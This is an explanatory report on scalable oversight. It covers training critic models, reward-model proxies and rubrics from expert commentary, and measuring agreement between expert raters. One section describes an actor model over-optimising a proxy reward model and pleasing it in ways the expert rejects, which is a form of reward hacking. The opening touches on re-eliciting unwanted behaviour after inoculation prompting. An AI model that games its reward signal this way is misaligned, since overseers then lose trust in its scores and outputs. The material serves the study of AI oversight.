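*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose such prompts for models trained with inoculation. The prompts most likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour were those that put the model into an internal state similar to the one the training instruction produced. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording, so a developer with access to the model's internals can find triggers that a person might not think of.

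Thirty outputs per prompt are too few, because even if none of them contains the fault, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 outputs from each model. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because results can differ greatly between runs. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the same prompt never triggered the unwanted behaviour in some models and triggered it 90% of the time in others.

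A more sensitive test uses the flawed reply y and the correction z from records that the developer kept out of training. If p₀ is the original model and p₁ the trained one, the change in preference for the flaw is

ΔS = [log p₁(y | x) − log p₁(z | x)] − [log p₀(y | x) − log p₀(z | x)].

Training can make a flawed reply more likely relative to its correction, even if the model hasn't yet produced the flawed reply. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses a measure of this kind of shift and found that it was positive for nine of ten validation pairs in each of its three models. But a model can commit the same fault in different words, so experts should still read a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

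## How can expert critiques train the model that does the overseeing?

A developer can use experts' critiques to build something that judges the replies they have no time to read. The supervisor's comment on the unopened post could be used in three ways:

| Route | What the developer does with the critique | What a new reply receives |
|---|---|---|
| Critic model | Trains a model to write it when shown the conversation and the faulty reply | A written description of the fault, which a person can check |
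| Reward model | Trains a model to reproduce the supervisor's judgement | A score, which helps to train another model |
| Rubric | Combines it with other comments into a list of criteria | A judgement against each criterion, such as "explores the client's worry before offering comfort" |

### Early critic models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models on critiques that people had written of models' summaries. They masked everything except the text the person had written. In one example, a summary said that a story about a quiet king took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

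People who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries written to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, so a lack of criticism is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

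OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors edited model-written programs to add subtle bugs, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the same program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

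Planting the bugs gave the contractors specific faults to look for. They agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse. A supervisor's archive has no planted faults, but some recordings show the consequences of a mistake, which could give reviewers a similar point of reference.

### Faults found and faults invented

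A critic that makes more comments catches more real bugs, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a critique of two passages scores 2.6, a critique of four scores 2.0, and each passage criticised adds λ to the score. The first critique ranks higher at λ = 0.2, by 3.0 to 2.8, but the second ranks higher at λ = 0.5, by 4.0 to 3.6. A developer can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough by changing λ, without retraining it. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting.

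On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. They preferred critiques people wrote with its help to unassisted ones in 60%. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) appears to rely on this second result when it states that people with the critic's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. Since 50% would mean no difference, the advantage is moderate. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and the main benefit of involving a person was fewer invented bugs. People often deleted the model's suggestions.

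### Trained critics since 2025

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent projects to use human commentary. Over 7,000 annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on AI answers, and other annotators used the comments to revise some of the answers. Researchers at NVIDIA trained one model on comments for 81,642 answers and another on the revisions. When these models criticised and edited a third model's drafts, the combined system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek R1 and 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

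The result shows that models can learn useful criticism from people, even on tasks without an answer key. But the system generated many drafts, so the score doesn't measure the value of the comments alone. Not all the annotators were specialists, although those who reviewed science and programming needed relevant qualifications.

A critic trained to imitate comments may still be unable to tell good work from bad. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding a critic when the actor's revised answer was correct. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either left wrong answers alone or led the actor to change right ones. They solved this by first rewarding the critic only for judging the original answer correctly. They then added the reward for correct revisions and kept a smaller reward for correct judgments.

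| Critic for Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH test | Actor's accuracy after revision | Critic's accuracy in judging right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | Not applicable |
| Trained to imitate critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Trained with Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The critic learned from tasks with known answers, without any human critiques. In counselling, an expert's verdict would have to replace the known answers. The training data would then need replies that experts had approved as well as ones they had criticised, or the critic could learn to find fault with every reply. FeedbackESConv already has both, because each reply is labelled as good enough or not.

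A developer can also reward a critique when a judge prefers the answer revised with it to the original. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used this method, with a language model as the judge, to raise a small critic's usefulness score from 70.8 to 81.1. Training on direct preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3. A developer could instead use a human learner's improvement as the reward, though collecting that data would take much longer.

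The most impressive results are in mathematical proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) combines a model that writes proofs with one that looks for errors in them. A second check on whether the reported errors are real greatly reduced the number of invented ones. The system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

But *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that even the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs for the right reasons. The model gpt-oss-120b correctly accepted over 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 32% of the invalid ones for the right reasons. On average, models rejected another 12.3% of the invalid proofs for reasons that did not match the experts' explanations. Expert commentary can reveal this problem, which a developer would miss by testing a critic only on its verdicts.

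### Reward models trained on commentary

Ye and Benton tested how far a limited number of expert judgements can go. Their *proxy* is a reward model about as capable as the actor, which learns to stand in for a more capable expert. The loop works like this:

1. The expert writes judgements of the actor's current outputs, and the developer uses them to train or instruct the proxy.
2. The actor trains by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores from the proxy.
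3. After a while, the actor finds ways to please the proxy that the expert would not approve of. This is *over-optimisation*.
4. The expert judges a fresh set of outputs, the developer updates the proxy, and training continues.

For example, a proxy for a counselling supervisor might learn that good replies usually contain a question. At first, the reward for questions improves the counsellor's replies. Later, the counsellor asks three questions in every reply, and the proxy still scores these replies highly even though the supervisor dislikes them.

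A short calculation shows why the comments need refreshing. Write R for the expert's score of an output, and A for how far the proxy's score of that output is above its average for the same task. A small step of training makes each output more likely in proportion to A. With η as the size of the step, the expert's average score then changes by about

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R · A].

The average E covers the outputs that the actor currently produces. If the proxy and the expert tend to agree about those outputs, the expert's score should rise. As the actor changes, the average covers different outputs, and the agreement can disappear. The formula is only approximate, and in some of the experiments the expert's score fell even while agreement was still positive.

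Ye and Benton measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

(score reached − starting score) / (score after training directly on the expert − starting score).

Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for short stories and 18 points for plans of AI safety experiments. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means gaining about 31 points. The next table shows how much of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert judgements it used than direct training.

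| Proxy | Stories (actor: Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (actor: Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a smaller set of comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a larger set of comments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with a smaller saving |

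Fine-tuning clearly works better than putting the expert's criteria in the instructions. For research plans, instructions that included the rubric did no better than the basic ones. Updating the rubrics also helped little after the first round.

The two approaches collected expert judgements on different schedules. With rubrics, the researchers bought 100 judgements after every 50 training steps to see whether the expert's opinion had fallen. These checks and the choice between rubrics took up most of the budget. Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough to refresh at fixed intervals. In the cheapest version for stories, the researchers bought 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps.

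In the story-writing experiment, full commentary made a proxy more robust than scores alone did. In a further test, proxies that learned from the expert's comments without the scores did as well as those that received both, closing about 80% of the gap. This is encouraging for professions whose reviewers rarely give scores.

Stronger language models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, played the experts. They explained their judgements at length, and they do not tire. Human supervisors' comments are often shorter and assume more shared knowledge, so the savings could be smaller with real people.

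As in actor training, an archive of trainees' sessions is most useful for the first round. A developer who spends the whole budget on the archive has nothing left for the part of the loop that corrects over-optimisation.

### Rubrics from comments

A rubric has the advantage that experts can read and correct it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* tests whether a language model can derive one from comments attached to particular passages. Each criterion states when to comment, what to say, where the criterion stops applying and what an example looks like. For the counselling case, a criterion might read:

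- **When:** the client has just mentioned a fear.
- **What to say:** the counsellor should find out more before offering comfort.
- **Limit:** this does not apply if the counsellor has already explored the fear.
- **Example:** "You'll be fine, you're obviously a strong person."

The program writes a first rubric and uses it to predict what the expert said about each passage. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on how closely it matches the expert's comment. The program then revises the rubric, using a record of which criteria led to which successes and failures, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

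| Comments to predict | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real) | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Student essays (real) | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the average improvement comes from the other seven tasks, where a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics. The average rose by about 2.4 points there, compared with 0.6 on the two tasks with real comments. The model-written comments follow explicit criteria by design, so they are an easier target than an expert's habits. Most of the overall gain came from the first rubric, and refinement added only 0.27 points.

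On the essays, showing the model three similar past comments provided much of the benefit without a rubric (a score of 8.39). A developer with a large archive might therefore start by searching it for similar comments.

The refined rubric for research proposals looks useful to a human reader. It grew from five criteria to nine, and the new ones cover problems such as literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. But one reviewer made all the comments on proposals, so the rubric describes that person's standards rather than the profession's.

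The test also specified which passage the model should comment on. An overseer has to find the faulty passage first, and being able to critique premature reassurance is of little use if the model doesn't detect it.

### Microsoft's finance study

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected criticism from many more professionals. At Microsoft, they asked 411 people who work in finance to compare AI-written briefs about companies. The participants chose the best of three answers to each question and wrote what they liked and what they would change. The researchers used the resulting 3,853 critiques, which covered 520 questions, to derive a rubric with criteria such as depth, clear structure and cited sources.

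A language model then improved the answers in two ways. In the first, it used the written critiques. In the second, it was given only the answer the professionals had voted for and the alternatives, and had to infer what made the chosen answer better. A hundred other professionals rated the results for 50 questions without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Version | Average rating (1 to 10) | Questions on which it rated highest |
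|---|---|---|
| Original winner of the vote | 6.87 | 18 |
| Refined from written critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Refined from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

Both refined versions beat the original, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.70). This seems to contradict Ye and Benton, who found a clear advantage for commentary. One reason may be the quality of the comments. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or had five words or fewer. Many asked for clearer headings, summaries or tables, which a language model could probably generate without expert help. Ling and colleagues also used the comments to edit answers once, whereas Ye and Benton's proxies had to withstand thousands of attempts to exploit them.

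The study never had the model revise the answer without votes or critiques, so the improvement may have come mostly from writing a second draft rather than from either kind of expert input. The ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because the participants were not specialists in every question and could have been impressed by good formatting.

Refinement made some good answers worse. Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained up to 4. Part of this pattern is statistical, since a generous rating for an original makes the improvement look smaller. But Ling and colleagues also saw unnecessary restructuring make strong answers less specific. A refinement system therefore needs a way to detect answers that should be left unchanged, as does the critic that talks an actor out of a correct answer.

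### Do human mistakes prepare a critic for AI mistakes?

Using recorded practice for oversight assumes that a critic trained on people's mistakes can catch those of AI models. This could fail even if the critic is excellent on people. The following invented figures show how:

| Fault | Share of trainees' faults | Share of AI model's faults | Critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures too early | 60% | 15% | 90% |
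| Asks a closed question at the wrong time | 35% | 15% | 80% |
| Refers to something the client never said | 5% | 70% | 20% |

The critic catches 83% of the trainees' faults (0.60 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%), but only about 40% of the faults in the AI model's work (0.15 × 90% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.70 × 20%). Testing the critic on more recordings of trainees would not reveal this drop.

CriticGPT was trained mostly on bugs that people had planted, and a version without the search over candidate critiques learned to overlook many types of error that were rare among them. The same critic still found more naturally occurring errors, and invented fewer errors, than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar length of time, which is some evidence that the training partly transferred.

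CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and its critiques may have influenced the reviewers.

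The contractors deliberately planted the bugs in code that a model had written, so the bugs were already closer to AI errors than a nervous trainee counsellor's recorded mistakes would be. Training on critiques of real novices could therefore transfer less well to AI errors.

Fluent errors are a particular concern. A trainee who doesn't understand a problem often hesitates or contradicts themselves, and a critic could learn to rely on these signs instead of judging the substance. An AI model may give bad advice in a calm, well-organised reply without them. The low scores for rejecting invalid proofs suggest that even strong models accept polished but faulty work.

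### Can experts criticise work beyond their skill?

An expert can't explain a fault they don't recognise, and a critic that imitates the expert may miss it too. CriticGPT's human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still missed many planted bugs, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved. In another experiment, critiques from a model did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to choose between a working and a failing solution to a difficult programming problem.

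A critic does not always need to be better than the person or model it criticises. A coach who cannot make a shot can still see that the player's elbow is out of position. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had weaker models criticise stronger models' answers, which the stronger models then revised.

| Test | Strong model's first answer | After a weaker model's critique |
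|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the critic itself scored only 40%, but the improvement there was just two problems out of 60. Only the improvement in following instructions is large, and much of that may come from having a second attempt. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the revised answers still scored 68.3%, well above the first answers. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, so it can't show how much the criticism added.

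Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on these critiques, using only the ones that had led to a correct answer. This filtering requires known correct answers, which are missing when the work exceeds the expert's skill.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tries to support the judge instead. A stronger model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and labels the answer. Allowing the critic to agree is sensible, because a critic that must always object will sometimes invent a fault. But the judge still has to recognise which objections are sound.

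### An experiment to measure transfer

A direct test would need trainees and current AI models to counsel the same clients, played by actors using text. Supervisors would review transcripts from both groups without knowing who wrote the replies, and would guess the author afterwards so that the researchers could check whether the disguise had worked. The researchers would then train three critics from the same starting model, using equal numbers of critiques:

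- one on trainees' sessions;
- one on AI models' sessions;
- one on half of each.

They would test these critics and the untrained model on new sessions by AI models. Each critic should be adjusted to raise the same number of false alarms, since otherwise one could win simply by objecting to everything. If R is the share of the AI models' faults that a critic catches, the transfer would be

T = (R trained on trainees − R untrained) / (R trained on AI − R untrained).

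If the untrained model catches 40% of faults, the critic trained on recordings of trainees catches 55% and the critic trained on AI sessions catches 70%, T is 15/30, or 0.5. Recordings of trainees would then provide half the benefit of the same number of AI sessions. About 350 faults would be enough to reliably distinguish a critic that catches 60% from one that catches 70%. The researchers should also report results for each type of fault.

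Supervisors may miss the most fluent errors in both the training and test data, so their judgement can't be the only standard. Researchers should plant and record faults in some of the test replies. A panel of more experienced supervisors could review the others with extra time and full case notes. The most informative faults would be those that the panel finds but the ordinary supervisors miss. If a critic trained on the ordinary supervisors' comments catches some of these, it has learned more than their individual verdicts. If it catches none, collecting more comments from the same supervisors is unlikely to help with work beyond their skill.

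## What should be done when experts disagree?

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging several supervisors' scores reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but if the supervisors belong to different schools of therapy, the average may reflect a standard none of them would defend. A developer therefore has to measure the disagreement and look for its cause before deciding whether and how to combine the judgements.

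### Measuring agreement

Suppose two supervisors read the same 100 utterances by a trainee counsellor and mark the faulty ones:

| | B marks a fault | B marks no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks a fault** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **A marks no fault** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of utterances on which they made the same choice, here 2 + 82 = 84%. That sounds high, but two people who each marked a tenth of the utterances at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With Pₒ as the observed agreement and Pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

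κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The supervisors agreed on two of the 18 utterances that at least one of them marked. If each had marked half of the utterances, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical evidence, therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked. In the example, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. The same marks can look almost worthless under kappa and very good under AC1. Someone training a critic model to find faults mainly needs to know how often experts agree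 on the faults, so a dataset should include all four counts.

For scores, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances:

ICC = V(performances) / [V(performances) + V(raters' strictness) + V(everything else)].

With variances of 4, 2 and 4, the ICC is 0.4. A common rule of thumb calls values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent. If the same raters scored a more uniform group of trainees, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, the ICC would fall to about 0.14. A low ICC can therefore mean that the experts disagree or that the performances hardly differ.

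An ordinary correlation doesn't measure whether one rater is stricter than another. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, two raters ranked ten surgical videos almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.954), yet their scores differed by 2.1 points on average.

### Reliability in the three professions

Trained raters can agree fairly well on a therapist's overall competence. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, consultants who rated the same 15 cognitive therapy sessions had an ICC of 0.61. They also agreed in 93% of sessions on whether the therapist had met the required standard, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many therapists passed. *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions*, a trial of a treatment for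 psychosis, reports 0.77 for 13 recordings.

Raters tend to agree less about how a therapist relates to people. *Evaluating Delivery of a CBT-Based Group Intervention for Schoolchildren With Emotional Problems* compared student raters with an expert and found ICCs from 0.40 to 0.74, with items on relational skills among the lowest. Coders of motivational interviewing in *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* showed a similar weakness. They reached good or excellent agreement on all but two measures, one of which was the count of utterances that go against the method. That count is the measure closest to a supervisor's critique.

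Surgeons agree well on small, clearly defined acts. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, four surgeons rated how colleagues placed clips during gallbladder removal, and their ratings had an ICC of 0.79. In *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, reviewers scored 27 aspects of the same type of operation, and the ICCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.83. The two lowest were for knowledge of the instruments and of the procedure, which a reviewer has to infer from what the surgeon does.

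For moots, the best evidence comes from a competition at Vanderbilt University in which 73 judges scored 160 students. Cheng and Farmer (2013), in *A Normalized Scoring Model for Law School Competitions*, modelled each score as

score = overall average + student's ability + judge's generosity + error.

The judges' generosity ranged from −14.9 to +10.8 points out of 100. This spread is about as large as the spread in students' ability, so a student's score depended heavily on who was on the panel. The judges had a detailed rubric, but Cheng, one of the judges, found it nearly impossible to follow while listening to the argument. At least one other judge ignored it and gave only a total.

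Judges may share criteria and still disagree about a performance. Wagoner and Molnar (2012), in *How Attorneys Judge Collegiate Mock Trials*, conducted 56 interviews with lawyers who had just judged a mock trial. The lawyers named mostly the same qualities, such as preparation and control of the witness in cross-examination, yet the two lawyers scoring a trial often gave different total scores. In a school speech contest that Wagoner and Molnar cite, judges agreed 65.5% of the time. A rubric built from what experts say they value could therefore look uncontroversial and still produce conflicting scores.

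### Training raters and adding more of them

Professional experience doesn't guarantee agreement. The assessors in *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a small study of veterinary surgeons, had extensive experience and had discussed the scale beforehand, but their agreement was low. The Swedish motivational interviewing coders, by contrast, had 120 hours of training and met every week to code together. The manual for their scale says coders generally need more than 40 hours to reach good agreement, according to *Primary care nurses’ performance in motivational interviewing*.

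Other tasks need less training. The raters in the psychosis trial had ten hours. *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students* concludes that students could judge simulated emergencies after a structured course, and that a few practice videos were enough. But some trainees do not reach the required standard. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of a therapy scale, only one of four psychology students met it after three days of instruction and ten practice sessions. Published agreement figures often describe only raters whom researchers selected for meeting such a standard, so a developer who hires supervisors without testing them should expect less agreement. Controlled evidence on rater training is also limited. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found only 14 prospective studies of how it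 affects physicians' evaluations.

The other option is to average more raters. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Studies don't always report the same version of the ICC, so their figures are easy to misread. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, surgeons and residents judged whether colleagues had exposed the right structures before cutting, with an ICC of 0.632. That is the reliability of the average of two scores, and for a single rater it would be about 0.46. The gap is larger in *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, where 20 surgeons rated an AI system that labels blood vessels on video. The ICC was 0.98 to 0.99 for their average rating but 0.76 to 0.81 for one surgeon, and with only ten videos, even the single-surgeon figures are very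 uncertain.

The next table applies the formula to surgical ratings and to psychiatrists' ratings of AI replies.

| What experts rated | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a surgical clip | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Exposing structures before cutting | 0.46 | 0.72 | 4 |
| AI replies on mental health, all scales | 0.27 | 0.53 | 9 |
| The same replies, on whether the AI makes its limits clear | 0.09 | 0.22 | 32 |

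A good score from 32 psychiatrists would still only show what their average opinion is.

### Do experts agree about AI systems' answers?

The psychiatrists' figures in the table come from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor on every scale. All the replies came from general-purpose chatbots, and if most were of similar quality, that would lower the ICC. But the psychiatrists plainly disagreed about whether the AI made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on that scale, while another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

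Experts also disagreed more about some dangerous subjects. Ratings of replies that might support suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues state that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in their results experts disagreed slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

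Physicians agree somewhat more when they only have to say whether a reply meets a written criterion. HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with AI models, includes 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so the observed 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

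Their analysis also suggests a cause. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Supplying the missing facts may therefore reduce disagreement, though this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation. Strictness also explained little, since differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, far less than the moot scores would suggest.

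OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half of the replies were undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if a fifth were.

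In *PSI-Bench* (2026), mental health professionals judged depressed patients simulated by language models. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.43 and 0.57.

When experts agree little with each other, agreeing with them equally well is a low bar for an AI judge, though developers often argue that it is good enough. In MedHELM, another medical test, clinicians reached an ICC of only 0.43 among themselves, and a panel of language models reached 0.47 with the clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas think the models were probably more consistent than the clinicians, not wiser.

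### Slips and missed moments

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, such as overlooking a sentence or choosing the wrong score. Researchers can measure slips by giving the same expert the same recording again some weeks later. In a study by Jackson and colleagues that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The HealthBench physicians and the three psychiatrists judged each item only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent.

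Experts can also seem to disagree because they comment on different moments. Suppose a session contains 12 faults that two supervisors would both recognise, and each picks four to discuss. If they choose independently and at random, they will have on average 4 × 4 / 12 ≈ 1.3 faults in common, so they will seem to disagree about most of the faults. The same can happen in *Ego-Exo4D*, where several experts commented on each video whenever they had something to say. A simple check is to show each supervisor the other's comments afterwards and ask whether they agree.

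### Schools and values

The psychiatrists disagreed for another reason. In interviews, one said he or she mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and never seek help. The third put cultural context first and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the AI said explicitly that it was not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, so more training on the scale wouldn't have produced agreement.

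That is probably right for the boundaries scale, where the interviews and scores match closely, but it is less certain elsewhere. The study had only one psychiatrist per school of thought, so it can't distinguish a school's influence from an individual's. The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every scale, then treats the third psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign of greater harm. If the definition is correct, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries was the least worried about harm, which fits the described philosophy less well. A better test would recruit several supervisors from each school and check whether they agree more within schools than between them.

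### Knowledge of the outcome

Reviewers judge the same decision more harshly if they know that it ended badly. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care without telling them the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

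Supervisors of trainees show the same bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch supervisors, most of them general practitioners, six written cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without checking for another. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered, which is above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 when the trainee's diagnosis proved wrong, which is below it.

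The supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad outcome, an average of 2.35 per case compared with 1.80. About 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so a developer couldn't remove the bias by deleting the few comments about the result. Coaches may have the same bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss is narrow and uninformative.

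Unlike slips, outcome bias can increase agreement between reviewers. If they all know that the patient died, they will all tend to find fault, and their kappa may be high. Adding reviewers or averaging their scores won't remove this bias.

A developer can collect two judgements, which hides the outcome at first without losing what later events reveal. The supervisor first hears the recording up to and including the counsellor's reply, with the facts the counsellor had at the time, and comments on the reply. The supervisor then hears what followed and may add to the comment, but not change it. Even the client's next sentence is a small outcome that can affect the judgement. The reassurance looked like a mistake because the man began talking about traffic, and a supervisor might have let it pass if the man had happened to keep talking about the letters.

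### Comparing comments

Scores are easy to compare, but it is often unclear whether two written comments agree. Suppose two supervisors criticise the same sentence, in which a counsellor tells a client he is strong. One writes that the counsellor comforted the client before finding out what he feared. The other writes that calling him strong makes it harder for him to admit he is frightened. Their reasons differ, but they might both suggest the same reply.

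To compare written feedback, van Sassen and colleagues had two experienced staff members divide it into single ideas and classify each one. After the two agreed on rules and practised together, their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 on whether a comment was about the process, 0.52 on whether it was about the outcome and 0.74 on whether the wording was polite. Judging whether two supervisors mean the same thing is harder than making these fairly simple distinctions, so some apparent disagreement between supervisors will come from the person or model comparing their comments.

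It helps to compare the supervisors' records field by field: whether they marked the same words, both considered them a fault, gave the same reason and proposed a similar correction. Agreement on the location and verdict may be enough to train a critic to flag passages, even if the reasons differ.

Missing comments are the hardest part to interpret. The kappa example works only because both supervisors judged all 100 utterances. In an ordinary archive, most of the 82 utterances that neither marked would have no comment, and as with moot feedback, that doesn't mean the supervisors approved of them. Experts may also leave something uncriticized because nobody asked them about it. Ling and colleagues mostly asked finance professionals what they liked and would change in the answer they preferred, so the lack of criticism of the other two answers isn't evidence of their quality either way.

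The record needs three possible values for each utterance: "fault", "no fault" and "not judged". For an existing archive, a developer can ask supervisors to judge a random sample of the uncommented utterances. If 5 out of 50 are faulty, then about a tenth of all the uncommented utterances are faulty.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 utterances and starts by having two supervisors judge each one, which takes 2,000 judgements. The table shows the estimated total number of judgements for five ways of handling disagreement.

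| Remedy | Assumption | Total judgements | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Nine raters, as for the AI replies | 9,000 | Slips |
| Adjudication | A third expert decides the 22.5% that split, as in HealthBench | 2,225 | Slips and missed moments |
| Weighting by accuracy | Both supervisors also judge 100 utterances with known answers | 2,200 | Differences in care or knowledge |
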